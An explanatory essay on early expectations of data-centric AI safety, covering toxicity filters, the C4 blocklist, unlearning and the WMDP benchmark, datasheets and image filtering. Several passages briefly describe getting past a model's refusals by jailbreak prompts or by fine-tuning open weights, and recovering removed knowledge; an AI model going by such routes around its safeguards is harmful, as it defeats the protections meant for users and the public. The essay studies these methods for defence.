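# Early expectations about data-centric AI safety, and how they turned out

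## What was expected of data-centric safety, and how can the expectations be scored?

Data-centric AI safety is the effort to make AI models safer by working on the data they learn from. Its practitioners filter text and images out of training sets, try to remove knowledge from models that have already learned it, or document what datasets contain so that others can judge whether to use them. Between 2018 and 2024, people came to expect four things of this work: filtering would remove harms without making models less capable, scale alone would make the choice of data unimportant, removed knowledge would be gone permanently, and documenting datasets would change how people build and use them.

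### How a model learns, and where people intervene

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system that learns by predicting strings of text from the text around them. Training software compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next prediction slightly better. Nobody enters facts by hand. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how a model can learn anything from the spelling of words to the fact that a tuba is too large for most backpacks during this stage. The model also learns slurs, stereotypes and laboratory protocols if the text contains them. Models that handle pictures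 learn similarly from images paired with captions.

Developers then usually add post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses a request. A model that refuses still has the underlying knowledge, and a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get past the refusal, can bring it out. The public can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so anyone can also get past its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Both methods are reasons to look at the model's original training data.

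The earliest intervention is data filtering, which means removing chosen material before the model trains on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the intuition that a model will not learn a harmful capability if its exposure to unsafe data is minimised. The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of words used to flag documents for removal or further checks. A more flexible tool is a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for some property. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), separates quality filtering, which targets low-grade text, from toxicity filtering, which targets rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. More recent work also targets dual-use knowledge, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety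 Report 2026* (2026) uses virology papers as its example, since a model trained on them may be better at helping with harmful biology. The size of the data makes complete filtering hard, and an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes how difficult it is to be sure that every harmful instance has been removed.

A developer who already has a trained model can try unlearning: changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) the goal takes this form:

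$$U(D, D_f, A(D)) \to M_u \approx A(D \setminus D_f)$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $D_f$ is the "forget set" to be removed, and $A$ is the training procedure, so $A(D)$ is the original model. The unlearning procedure $U$ turns it into a new model, $M_u$, which should resemble $A(D \setminus D_f)$, the model that the same training would have produced without the forget set. Exact unlearning guarantees that the two are statistically indistinguishable. This takes too much computation for large language models, so practical methods aim only for an approximate match.

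The last kind of intervention is data documentation, a written account of where a dataset came from, what it contains, how its makers processed it and what it is fit for. The usual format is the datasheet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the model card, which documents a trained model, and the data card, which is for teams that work with a dataset. Documentation doesn't change a model directly, so it can affect safety only through the decisions of people who write or read it.

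### What people expected

**Filtering without losing performance.** An early and influential filter was designed to clean web text, with no particular safety goal. Raffel and colleagues at Google used it to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), about 750 gigabytes of English text from a public archive of web pages. They dropped very short pages, pages with a curly bracket (a sign of program code) and pages with dummy text. They also "removed any page that contained any word" on a public list of obscenities, because they considered offensive language, like code and dummy text, "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider".

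They tested this modest claim about usefulness by pretraining one model on C4 and another on an unfiltered version eight times larger. The model trained on the unfiltered version did worse on every benchmark, scoring 68.04 against 71.36 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. But the unfiltered version dropped every cleaning rule except the selection of English pages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blocklist, and the benchmarks didn't measure harm. The stronger claim, that a filter removes the harm and the model loses nothing of value, was more often assumed than argued for. Wang and colleagues observe that many developers of prominent models either disclosed nothing about how they built their pretraining data or listed their techniques without giving reasons or effects. A developer who reuses a filter this way is assuming, without having to argue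 for it, that the model loses nothing of value.

Some developers expected filtering to remove useful data and accepted the loss. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of how the company prepared the data for an image generator, says staff set their classifiers to catch all the bad images even if that meant losing good ones. Claims that filtering doesn't reduce performance have since become more common and slightly more careful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says filtering hazardous content has "no cost to performance on unrelated tasks", and the word "unrelated" leaves open whether performance on related tasks suffers.

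*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALIGN, a model that learns to match images with text. Earlier image-text datasets needed heavy cleaning and had stayed at around ten million examples. The ALIGN team collected 1.8 billion images with whatever captions accompanied them on web pages, and wrote in their abstract that "the scale of our corpus can make up for its noise".

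"Noise" in that sentence means captions that fit their pictures badly, and "make up for" refers to scores on retrieval and classification tests. In ALIGN's own comparison, noisy data did worse than the same amount of clean data and did better only when there was four times as much of it. ALIGN also kept some filters, including one for pornographic images, and closed by asking for further analysis before anyone used the model in practice, because harmful text in the captions could reinforce the same harms. So the modest version of the claim is that enough mismatched captions can beat a small number of good ones on standard tasks. The strong version is that at sufficient scale it hardly matters what goes in. People have applied the strong version both to how capable the model becomes and to how much harm the bad part of the data does, but ALIGN's sentence is only about capability.

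No one defended the strong version as a general proposition, but it is easy to see where it could come from. The best-known formula for how language models improve, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 and which Wang and colleagues reproduce, is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ its number of parameters, $D$ now the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and the other letters are constants. The data enter the formula only as a count. Whatever the tokens say is hidden in the constants, and a reader who takes the formula as a recipe will go looking for more text before better text. Bender and colleagues identified a related assumption in 2021, that a very large crawl of the web must be broadly representative of how people see the world.

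**Permanent removal.** The clearest statement of the third expectation, which concerns unlearning, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The paper released a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as a proxy for knowledge too dangerous to publish. (It reports 4,157 questions, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset, so scores from different papers may not rest on identical questions.) It also introduced an unlearning method, which it called CUT and most later work calls RMU. The paper argued that refusal training can fail, but that even after a jailbreak, "unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge necessary to enable malicious users". A primary motivation it gave was to make the knowledge "irrecoverable, even when subject to optimization pressure", meaning even when an attacker uses automated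 search to recover it.

The same paper contains a much more limited claim. Li and colleagues had in mind closed models, which a company runs on its own servers and customers reach only through an interface. They stated that their method does not prevent relearning in models whose parameters are public. They called unlearning "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution" and reported that it had also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which they had wanted to keep. The strong version did appear in print, but a reader had to ignore these qualifications to conclude that the knowledge was "gone for good" from every kind of model.

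The second branch of the expectation concerns knowledge that a model never learned. OpenAI's reason for filtering so aggressively in 2022 was that developers can always teach a model more later, whereas it is "much harder to make the model forget something that it has already learned". By 2026 the wording was stronger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* includes the claim that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". A few lines later, it cautions that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it through a search tool. The two branches have not always had the same supporters. Li and colleagues trusted unlearning but doubted filtering, because they thought users could add the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning.

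In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in March 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents components, with a sheet describing each one's characteristics and recommended uses. In the January 2020 version, they hoped that datasheets would "encourage the machine learning community to prioritize transparency and accountability". They expected that answering the datasheet's questions would make dataset creators think about risks early enough to change course, and that the answers would give people looking for a dataset enough information to choose a suitable one and avoid misusing it.

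Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that datasheets "do not provide a complete solution to mitigating unwanted biases", since no one can foresee every use of a dataset, and a datasheet does not prove what the dataset contains. Writing one takes time and may expose a company to legal risk, and they expected dataset makers to do it only where the task fitted into their existing workflows. They never argued for the strong version, that once a format exists the field will document its data and behave better as a result, although the 2020 text reports that datasheets had "already begun to increase transparency and accountability". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* continues in the spirit of the strong version, saying that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet.

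### Who doubted early

Several researchers were sceptical well before the large experiments. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) concluded that attempts to remove gender bias from word embeddings mostly hid it. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. The usual measure of a word's bias was its projection on a "gender direction", $\vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$, and the best-known repair removed all bias by that measure, setting the projection to zero for words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had an algorithm sort the repaired versions into two groups without any labels. The groups matched the original male and female associations with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before the repair. "Nurse", for example, was still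 close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", though no longer to "she". A simple classifier trained on 1,000 repaired words predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy.

Bender and colleagues criticized both filtering and scale. They objected to scale partly because of who writes the web. Two thirds of American users of Reddit, whose links supplied the training data for the language model GPT-2, were men, and surveys put women and girls at no more than 15 percent of Wikipedia's editors. A bigger crawl of the same sources repeats the imbalance. Filtering could make it worse. The C4 blocklist consists overwhelmingly of words about sex, some of which gay communities use to describe themselves, so it would remove some text by and for those communities along with the pornography. Bender and colleagues were hopeful about documentation if developers collected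 only as much data as they could afford to document, a condition that conflicts directly with the push for scale. They warned that developers would otherwise build up "documentation debt", datasets too large for anyone to document after the fact.

### How to tell whether an expectation held

The strong versions of these expectations use words like "no cost", "unimportant" and "for good", so a single sound counterexample can refute them. Test results can only partly support them. If an attack fails to recover removed knowledge, a greater effort might still succeed, and a filtered model that matches an unfiltered one on four tests may differ on a fifth. The modest versions are harder to refute and more useful to a developer because they have conditions attached. The table lists what would count as evidence in each case.

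| Expectation | Counts for it | Counts against it | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering removes harm at no cost | Less harm, and equal skill even in subjects close to the removed material | Lost skill, or worse handling of some group's language | Two models that differ only in the filter |
| Scale makes data choices unimportant | The gap between careful and careless data closes as models and datasets grow | The gap persists or widens | The same data choices at several sizes |
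| Removed knowledge is gone for good | Restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it | Quick recovery by prompting or brief fine-tuning | A model that never saw the material |
| Documentation changes practice | People build, choose or withdraw datasets differently because of it | Documents are absent, empty or without effect on decisions | Practice before and after, or with and without documents |

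How much we can conclude from a result depends on what was compared. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is an example of a clean comparison. Its researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the data. Any systematic difference between the models must therefore come from the filter. Few groups can afford this, and weaker designs are common. Some studies compare models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides their data. Others change several filters at once, as in the C4 test.

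The definition of unlearning implies the ideal comparison, which is with a model that never saw the data. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes retraining without the data as the gold standard and points to TOFU, a benchmark that makes the comparison practical by using invented authors. Researchers can teach these authors to one model and leave them out of another. They can't do the same with real hazardous knowledge, which is scattered over countless documents, and Li and colleagues had no copy of their models that had never read any virology. They compared each unlearned model with its original version and with random guessing, which is informative but doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or still has it and doesn't reveal it.

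The choice of models matters nearly as much. A finding about a closed model does not carry over to one that anybody can fine-tune, because the attacker can do different things. Size matters too. Li and colleagues worked with models of 7 and 34 billion parameters, and a claim about the largest systems needs either a test at that size or a trend across several sizes that supports it. The second expectation is about the trend itself, so a result at one size, however large, cannot confirm or refute it.

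Scoring these expectations also requires a measure that the repair does not directly target. Gonen and Goldberg's general lesson is that a targeted measure can show that the repair worked as designed, but not that it removed the problem. This applies to toxicity, which researchers usually score with an automatic classifier. Bender and colleagues cite findings that one widely used classifier gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mention marginalised groups. If such a classifier is used both to select the text to remove and to score the resulting model, its mistakes will be counted as successes.

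Each WMDP question offers four answers, so pure guessing scores 25 percent. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but that a high score does not prove danger, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. To check WMDP as a proxy, they compared it with 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive, and their two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. They recognised that a model with a low score after unlearning might still retain the knowledge and fail to give it, so they also searched its internal activity for the answers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* names verification as a key challenge for the whole field. Scoring the third expectation therefore starts with a low test score but depends mainly on attempts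 to recover the knowledge.

Average scores can hide the abilities a model loses when data is filtered or unlearned. Many studies report general ability as an average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. If a filter or an unlearning method reduces a model's score on one subject from 75 percent to the level of guessing, and every subject counts equally, the average drops by less than one point, which is easy to mistake for noise. To support a claim that a method causes no loss of ability, a study needs to report scores on subjects closely related to the removed material. For toxicity filters, it also needs to include tests on the dialects and communities whose text the filter is most likely to discard.

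Documentation is hard to study with experiments of this kind, so the evidence has to come from records of how many datasets have a datasheet, how complete the answers are, and whether the answers changed anyone's decisions. Adoption is the easiest of these to measure, and most of what Gebru and colleagues could report in 2020 was evidence of adoption, such as datasets that researchers had released with datasheets and pilot projects at large companies. Their hope, however, was that datasheets would change people's decisions.

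## Did filtering out toxic text and explicit images come without a cost?

No. In controlled tests, models trained on text without its most toxic documents produced less toxic text, but they usually got worse at unrelated tasks. Their performance also fell more on text by and about groups that abusers often target than on other text. Developers of image generators had a similar problem in 2022, when their filters for explicit pictures also removed many harmless pictures of people.

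### How a toxicity filter works, and why it errs

Most researchers who have tested toxicity filters used the same classifier, Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit developed. Annotators read comments from online forums and marked those that contained insults, threats, profanity or attacks on someone's identity. A model then learned from these labels to give any text a score between 0 and 1. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that this score is a probability, so a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but isn't necessarily more toxic.

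To filter a dataset, a developer chooses a threshold and drops every document that scores above it. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the developer's goals. A lower threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text.

Toxicity filters disproportionately remove harmless writing by and about minorities, the people the filters should protect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train the filters. Many annotators don't know African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and misjudge ordinary sentences in it as toxic. Words like "gay" and "Muslim" are also more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, because so much abuse is directed at minorities. A filter trained on these comments will treat both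 the dialect and the identity words as signs of abuse.

### What a word list removed from C4

A blocklist makes cruder mistakes because it ignores context. The list that Raffel and colleagues used for C4 originally kept offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a false alarm does very little harm. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) built C4 with and without the list, keeping every other cleaning rule the same. The list removed about 8 percent of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21 percent of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

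Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. They also used 22 patterns to find mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that documents mentioning a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22 percent and 36 percent, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The list was therefore right about most of these documents, but it still removed a good deal of ordinary writing about same-sex marriage and dating.

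The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document its most likely variety of English, using a statistical model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. One reason is that some listed words are slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves.

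Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 must come from the crawl itself or from the other cleaning rules, although the blocklist made it worse. Only 0.07 percent of the documents in the finished dataset are in that dialect. Restoring the 42 percent of documents in the dialect that the blocklist removed would raise the share to only about 0.11 percent.

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text, and added that hateful writing often contains no listed word. They predicted that models trained on C4 would do badly on text from and about minorities, but did not test this by comparing models trained with and without the blocklist.

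### What filtered models lost, and on whose text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind ran a similar test with Perspective API instead of a word list. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model separately on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, which excluded documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. These thresholds are far stricter than the recommended range, and they left 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents. The blocklist had already filtered all four datasets, so the experiment measures the effect of additional filtering.

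The filters reduced toxic output. Welbl and colleagues gave each model the openings of web texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test, and generated 25 continuations of each opening. When the opening was harmless, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation 44 percent of the time, and the most strictly filtered model did so 17 percent of the time. When the opening was toxic, the rates were 87 and 41 percent. Human raters also judged the filtered models less toxic.

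A method that didn't require retraining the model did better on the same test. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations at a time from the unfiltered model and used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. This reduced the rates to 5 percent for harmless openings and 31 percent for toxic ones. It only helps while the developer controls the software that runs the model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier.

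The strictest filter also made the model considerably worse at predicting text. Its loss, the average prediction error per token, rose to about that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of the size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Much of the damage was in text that the filter had targeted. Loss rose by 34 percent on the most toxic documents, but it also rose by 7 percent on the least toxic, where nobody had wanted the model to get worse. Human raters, however, found the filtered models' writing about as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant as the unfiltered model's.

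Welbl and colleagues then compared the loss on text about different groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, but filtering raised the loss on those sentences the most. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, although the unfiltered model was already worse at predicting the African American English tweets (5.53 against 4.77). The gender and ethnicity results are especially informative because the unfiltered model was not already worse at predicting the text that filtering affected most.

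These gaps may understate the problem, because average loss is a forgiving measure of bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that reject a finished output. If such a filter accepts at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of outputs, then for a document of $n$ tokens

$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le -\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

whatever the filter rejects. With an acceptance rate of 1 percent and a document of 100 tokens, the increase cannot exceed 0.046. A filter could reject every output that mentions a female actor and still have almost no effect on the average. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss demonstrates bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

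Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They took GPT-2, which was already trained, and compared four ways of making it less toxic. The closest to data filtering was fine-tuning the model on comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steer the choice of words during generation, and the fourth picks the least toxic of ten outputs. None of the four filters a pretraining dataset, although Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence about detoxifying training data.

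Their test of dialect is stronger than Welbl and colleagues' because they used pairs of tweets with the same content, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions, and the ratio grew to almost 400 as they turned up the strength of GeDi. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority, and by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English.

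Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked crowdworkers to compare the completions with those of unmodified GPT-2. The detoxified models' completions were less toxic but usually less fluent, and they were worse on every measure of quality when the tweet was in African American English. The largest drop was in staying on topic. The researchers acknowledge that part of the general loss of quality probably comes from detoxifying the models on forum comments but testing them on tweets. But the gap between dialects appeared with every detoxification method.

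### When the toxicity score stops meaning much

Perspective API's mistakes also make it a less reliable measure of success, especially for a model whose training data it has filtered. Welbl and colleagues checked its scores by having people rate 300 outputs from each version of the model, with at least three raters per output.

Across the methods, average human ratings and average automatic scores fell together, so the scores were a fair guide to whether a method worked at all. But among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, human raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores would predict, and the disagreement grew as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most high-scoring outputs were false alarms. Of the outputs from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering until those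 scores fell would mainly be training the model to avoid the word.

The scores also exaggerated the difference between dialects. When prompted with a tweet in African American English, the most strictly filtered model produced at least one toxic continuation 22 percent of the time according to Perspective, compared with 14 percent for White-aligned English. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both, although with only 100 samples per group they could have missed a modest difference. Their judgements are a better standard than the classifier's but still imperfect, because raters often disagreed with one another.

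### How much ability a filter costs

Welbl and colleagues used extreme thresholds, so their experiment doesn't show how much a moderate filter hurts a model's performance. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) answer that question in the most detail in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing one property of the data at a time. For the toxicity experiments, they started with C4 without its blocklist and filtered it with Perspective API at five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. They then fine-tuned every model the same way for each task. The table gives their results as percentage changes from the model trained on all the data.

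| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

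Many developers would accept the tradeoff at a threshold of 0.7, where toxic output falls by almost a quarter and other abilities fall by 1 to 2 percent. That loss is small, but it grows with each stricter threshold. Even the strictest filter, which removed 39 percent of the data, only halved the toxic output.

A change of 1 percent at a single threshold in the table could be chance. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of detection scores for the model trained on all of C4, one with their toxicity experiments and one with their text-quality experiments, and on one test the two scores differ by 1.9 points. The steady decline from one threshold to the next is better evidence of a real effect.

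The losses also varied between tests, which the averages don't show. With the strictest filter, the score on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements about minorities, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the hardest round of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A model trained on little abusive text can still recognise typical abuse but is worse at recognising disguised abuse, which is a serious drawback for content moderation. The inverse filter gave the best results on all the detection tests, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it for models intended for detection.

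The decline in question answering is harder to explain, because the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse because they had less text to learn from, but their results on quality filtering make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. When they used a different classifier to remove low-quality text and kept 73 percent of C4, question answering improved by 1.2 percent. The toxicity filter kept 76 percent and reduced it by 2.0 percent. Since the two datasets were about the same size, what the filters removed must matter as well as how much they removed.

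One likely reason is that documents with high toxicity scores are often good training material. In C4 they were 2.5 times as long as average. Longpre and colleagues repeated some of the tests on the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources. Books contained the most profanity and sexual content of any source in it, and also ranked among the highest for quality. Leaving all books out of the Pile lowered toxic output by 6.2 percent and question-answering performance by 2.7 percent. Removing low-quality text from C4 raised toxic output by 7 to 11 percent. These results contradict Raffel and colleagues' assumption that offensive language is just another kind of useless text. They also mean that developers who filter for both quality and toxicity partly undo the effects of one with the other.

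### Could some toxic text make a model safer?

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output straight after pretraining, but most people only use models that have also been post-trained. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team behind WMDP) asked whether toxic text in pretraining might make post-training easier. They reasoned that a model can avoid toxicity more precisely if it represents toxicity clearly.

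Their argument starts from how a neural network represents concepts. Each concept, or feature, corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A network usually has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing the activity along one of them disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

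$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each $v$ is a unit vector. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature shares nothing with the others, and 1 means that it coincides with one of them. When $N$ features share $M$ dimensions and $N > M$, at least one feature must have an entanglement of $\sqrt{(N-M)/((N-1)M)}$ or more.

Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy network with 4 dimensions and 12 features, for which this minimum is 0.43. The features were short repeating sequences from three simple generators, and they varied how much of the training data came from one generator. That generator's features were more entangled than the rest when its sequences were rare, but their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the average of the other features as the sequences became more common. By analogy, a language model that has seen little abuse may represent toxicity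 in a direction that overlaps with common, harmless concepts, and steering it away from toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

Next, they trained real language models using the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5. They trained two models at each step to reduce the effect of chance. A moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and toxicity detection kept improving as the share grew.

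Entanglement is hard to calculate in a real language model because the number of features is hard to estimate, so Li and colleagues used probes instead. These are simple classifiers that try to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is reading a toxic text. They trained one for each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of a text, and compared the model trained without 4chan data with the one trained on 25 percent 4chan data. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 4chan data. More importantly, that model had more heads whose probes were very accurate, and steering uses those heads. This supports the idea that the model with 4chan data represents toxicity more clearly, but it doesn't directly show that toxicity overlaps less with other concepts.

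The main experiment used inference-time intervention, which shifts the activity of selected heads while the model generates text. Li and colleagues shifted 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They measured damage to general ability by the model's loss on ordinary web text.

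| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

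Without steering, the model with 10 percent 4chan data was clearly more toxic, but at every strength of steering it was less toxic. Although it had learned to write more abuse, steering could suppress that abuse more completely because the direction was clearer.

Steering of the same strength damages the two models to different degrees, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model's advantage is still large. It scored 16.25 under weak steering (loss 2.65), while the clean model scored 19.82 even under strong steering (loss 2.88). On RealToxicityPrompts, most of the advantage disappears. The 4chan model scored 14.28 under medium steering (loss 2.85), and the clean model scored 13.33 under strong steering (loss 2.88).

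Other kinds of post-training gave mixed results. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples barely benefited from the 4chan data; ToxiGen scores were 37.62 with it and 39.27 without. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, benefited a lot, with RealToxicityPrompts scores of 13.02 for the model trained on 10 percent 4chan data and 29.67 for the clean one. On 200 adversarial prompts, strongly steered models gave harmful answers 38.5 percent of the time if trained with 4chan data and 46 percent if trained without it. When the models were not steered, the rates were 82 and 80 percent respectively.

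Li and colleagues tested one small model size and one kind of harm, which is too little to support their claim of a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data. Toxicity under steering was lowest at about 10 percent 4chan data and rose again beyond that, although it stayed below the level of the clean model, and the best share for a larger model could be quite different. All the toxicity scores came from Perspective API, and no human raters checked them. A developer who releases the weights of a model trained on 4chan data also gives everyone the more toxic, unsteered version. For toxicity, the experiment undermines the assumption that removing bad text always makes the final product safer, but it doesn't show that developers should add such text. Developers can also rewrite harmful text into a safer form instead of keeping or deleting it, as Maini and colleagues did in their work on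 safety pretraining.

### Filtering explicit images

The case for filtering is stronger for image generators, since an explicit or violent picture can be harmful in itself. In 2022 OpenAI tested the filters for its image generator DALL·E 2 by training two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, with identical settings. It trained one on all the images and the other on those left after classifiers had removed sexual and violent ones. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material when asked for it.

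The filtered model also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI's staff counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14 percent less frequent and "man" 6 percent less frequent. They suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Birhane and colleagues' audits of LAION, a large public collection of images and captions, support the first explanation.

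OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its own example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs. Counting every remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, the staff trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each image the weight

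$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being "unfiltered", the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. They deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories, such as pictures of women, instead of copying the original filter.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1 percent of their original values, and the model's pictures were much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where staff had noticed a bias. So a developer can repair this side effect if someone looks for it. Reweighting can restore the proportion of women, but it can't restore the variety lost with the images the filters removed. OpenAI estimated that the filters had cut about 5 percent of the dataset, and that most of those images had not broken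 its rules.

Removing images doesn't always make an image generator worse. In the same project, OpenAI removed almost a quarter of the dataset's images because they were near-duplicates of others, and human judges slightly preferred the resulting model. As with text, how much filtering harms a model depends on what is removed.

Stability AI had more trouble with Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator released in November 2022. The company used an automatic detector to remove adult content from the training images. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the next version, 2.1, gives the cut-off as an "unsafe" score of 0.1 and describes it as conservative. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the decision to users as a choice between a model that could draw children and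 one that could draw pornography, because he said allowing both would be a disaster.

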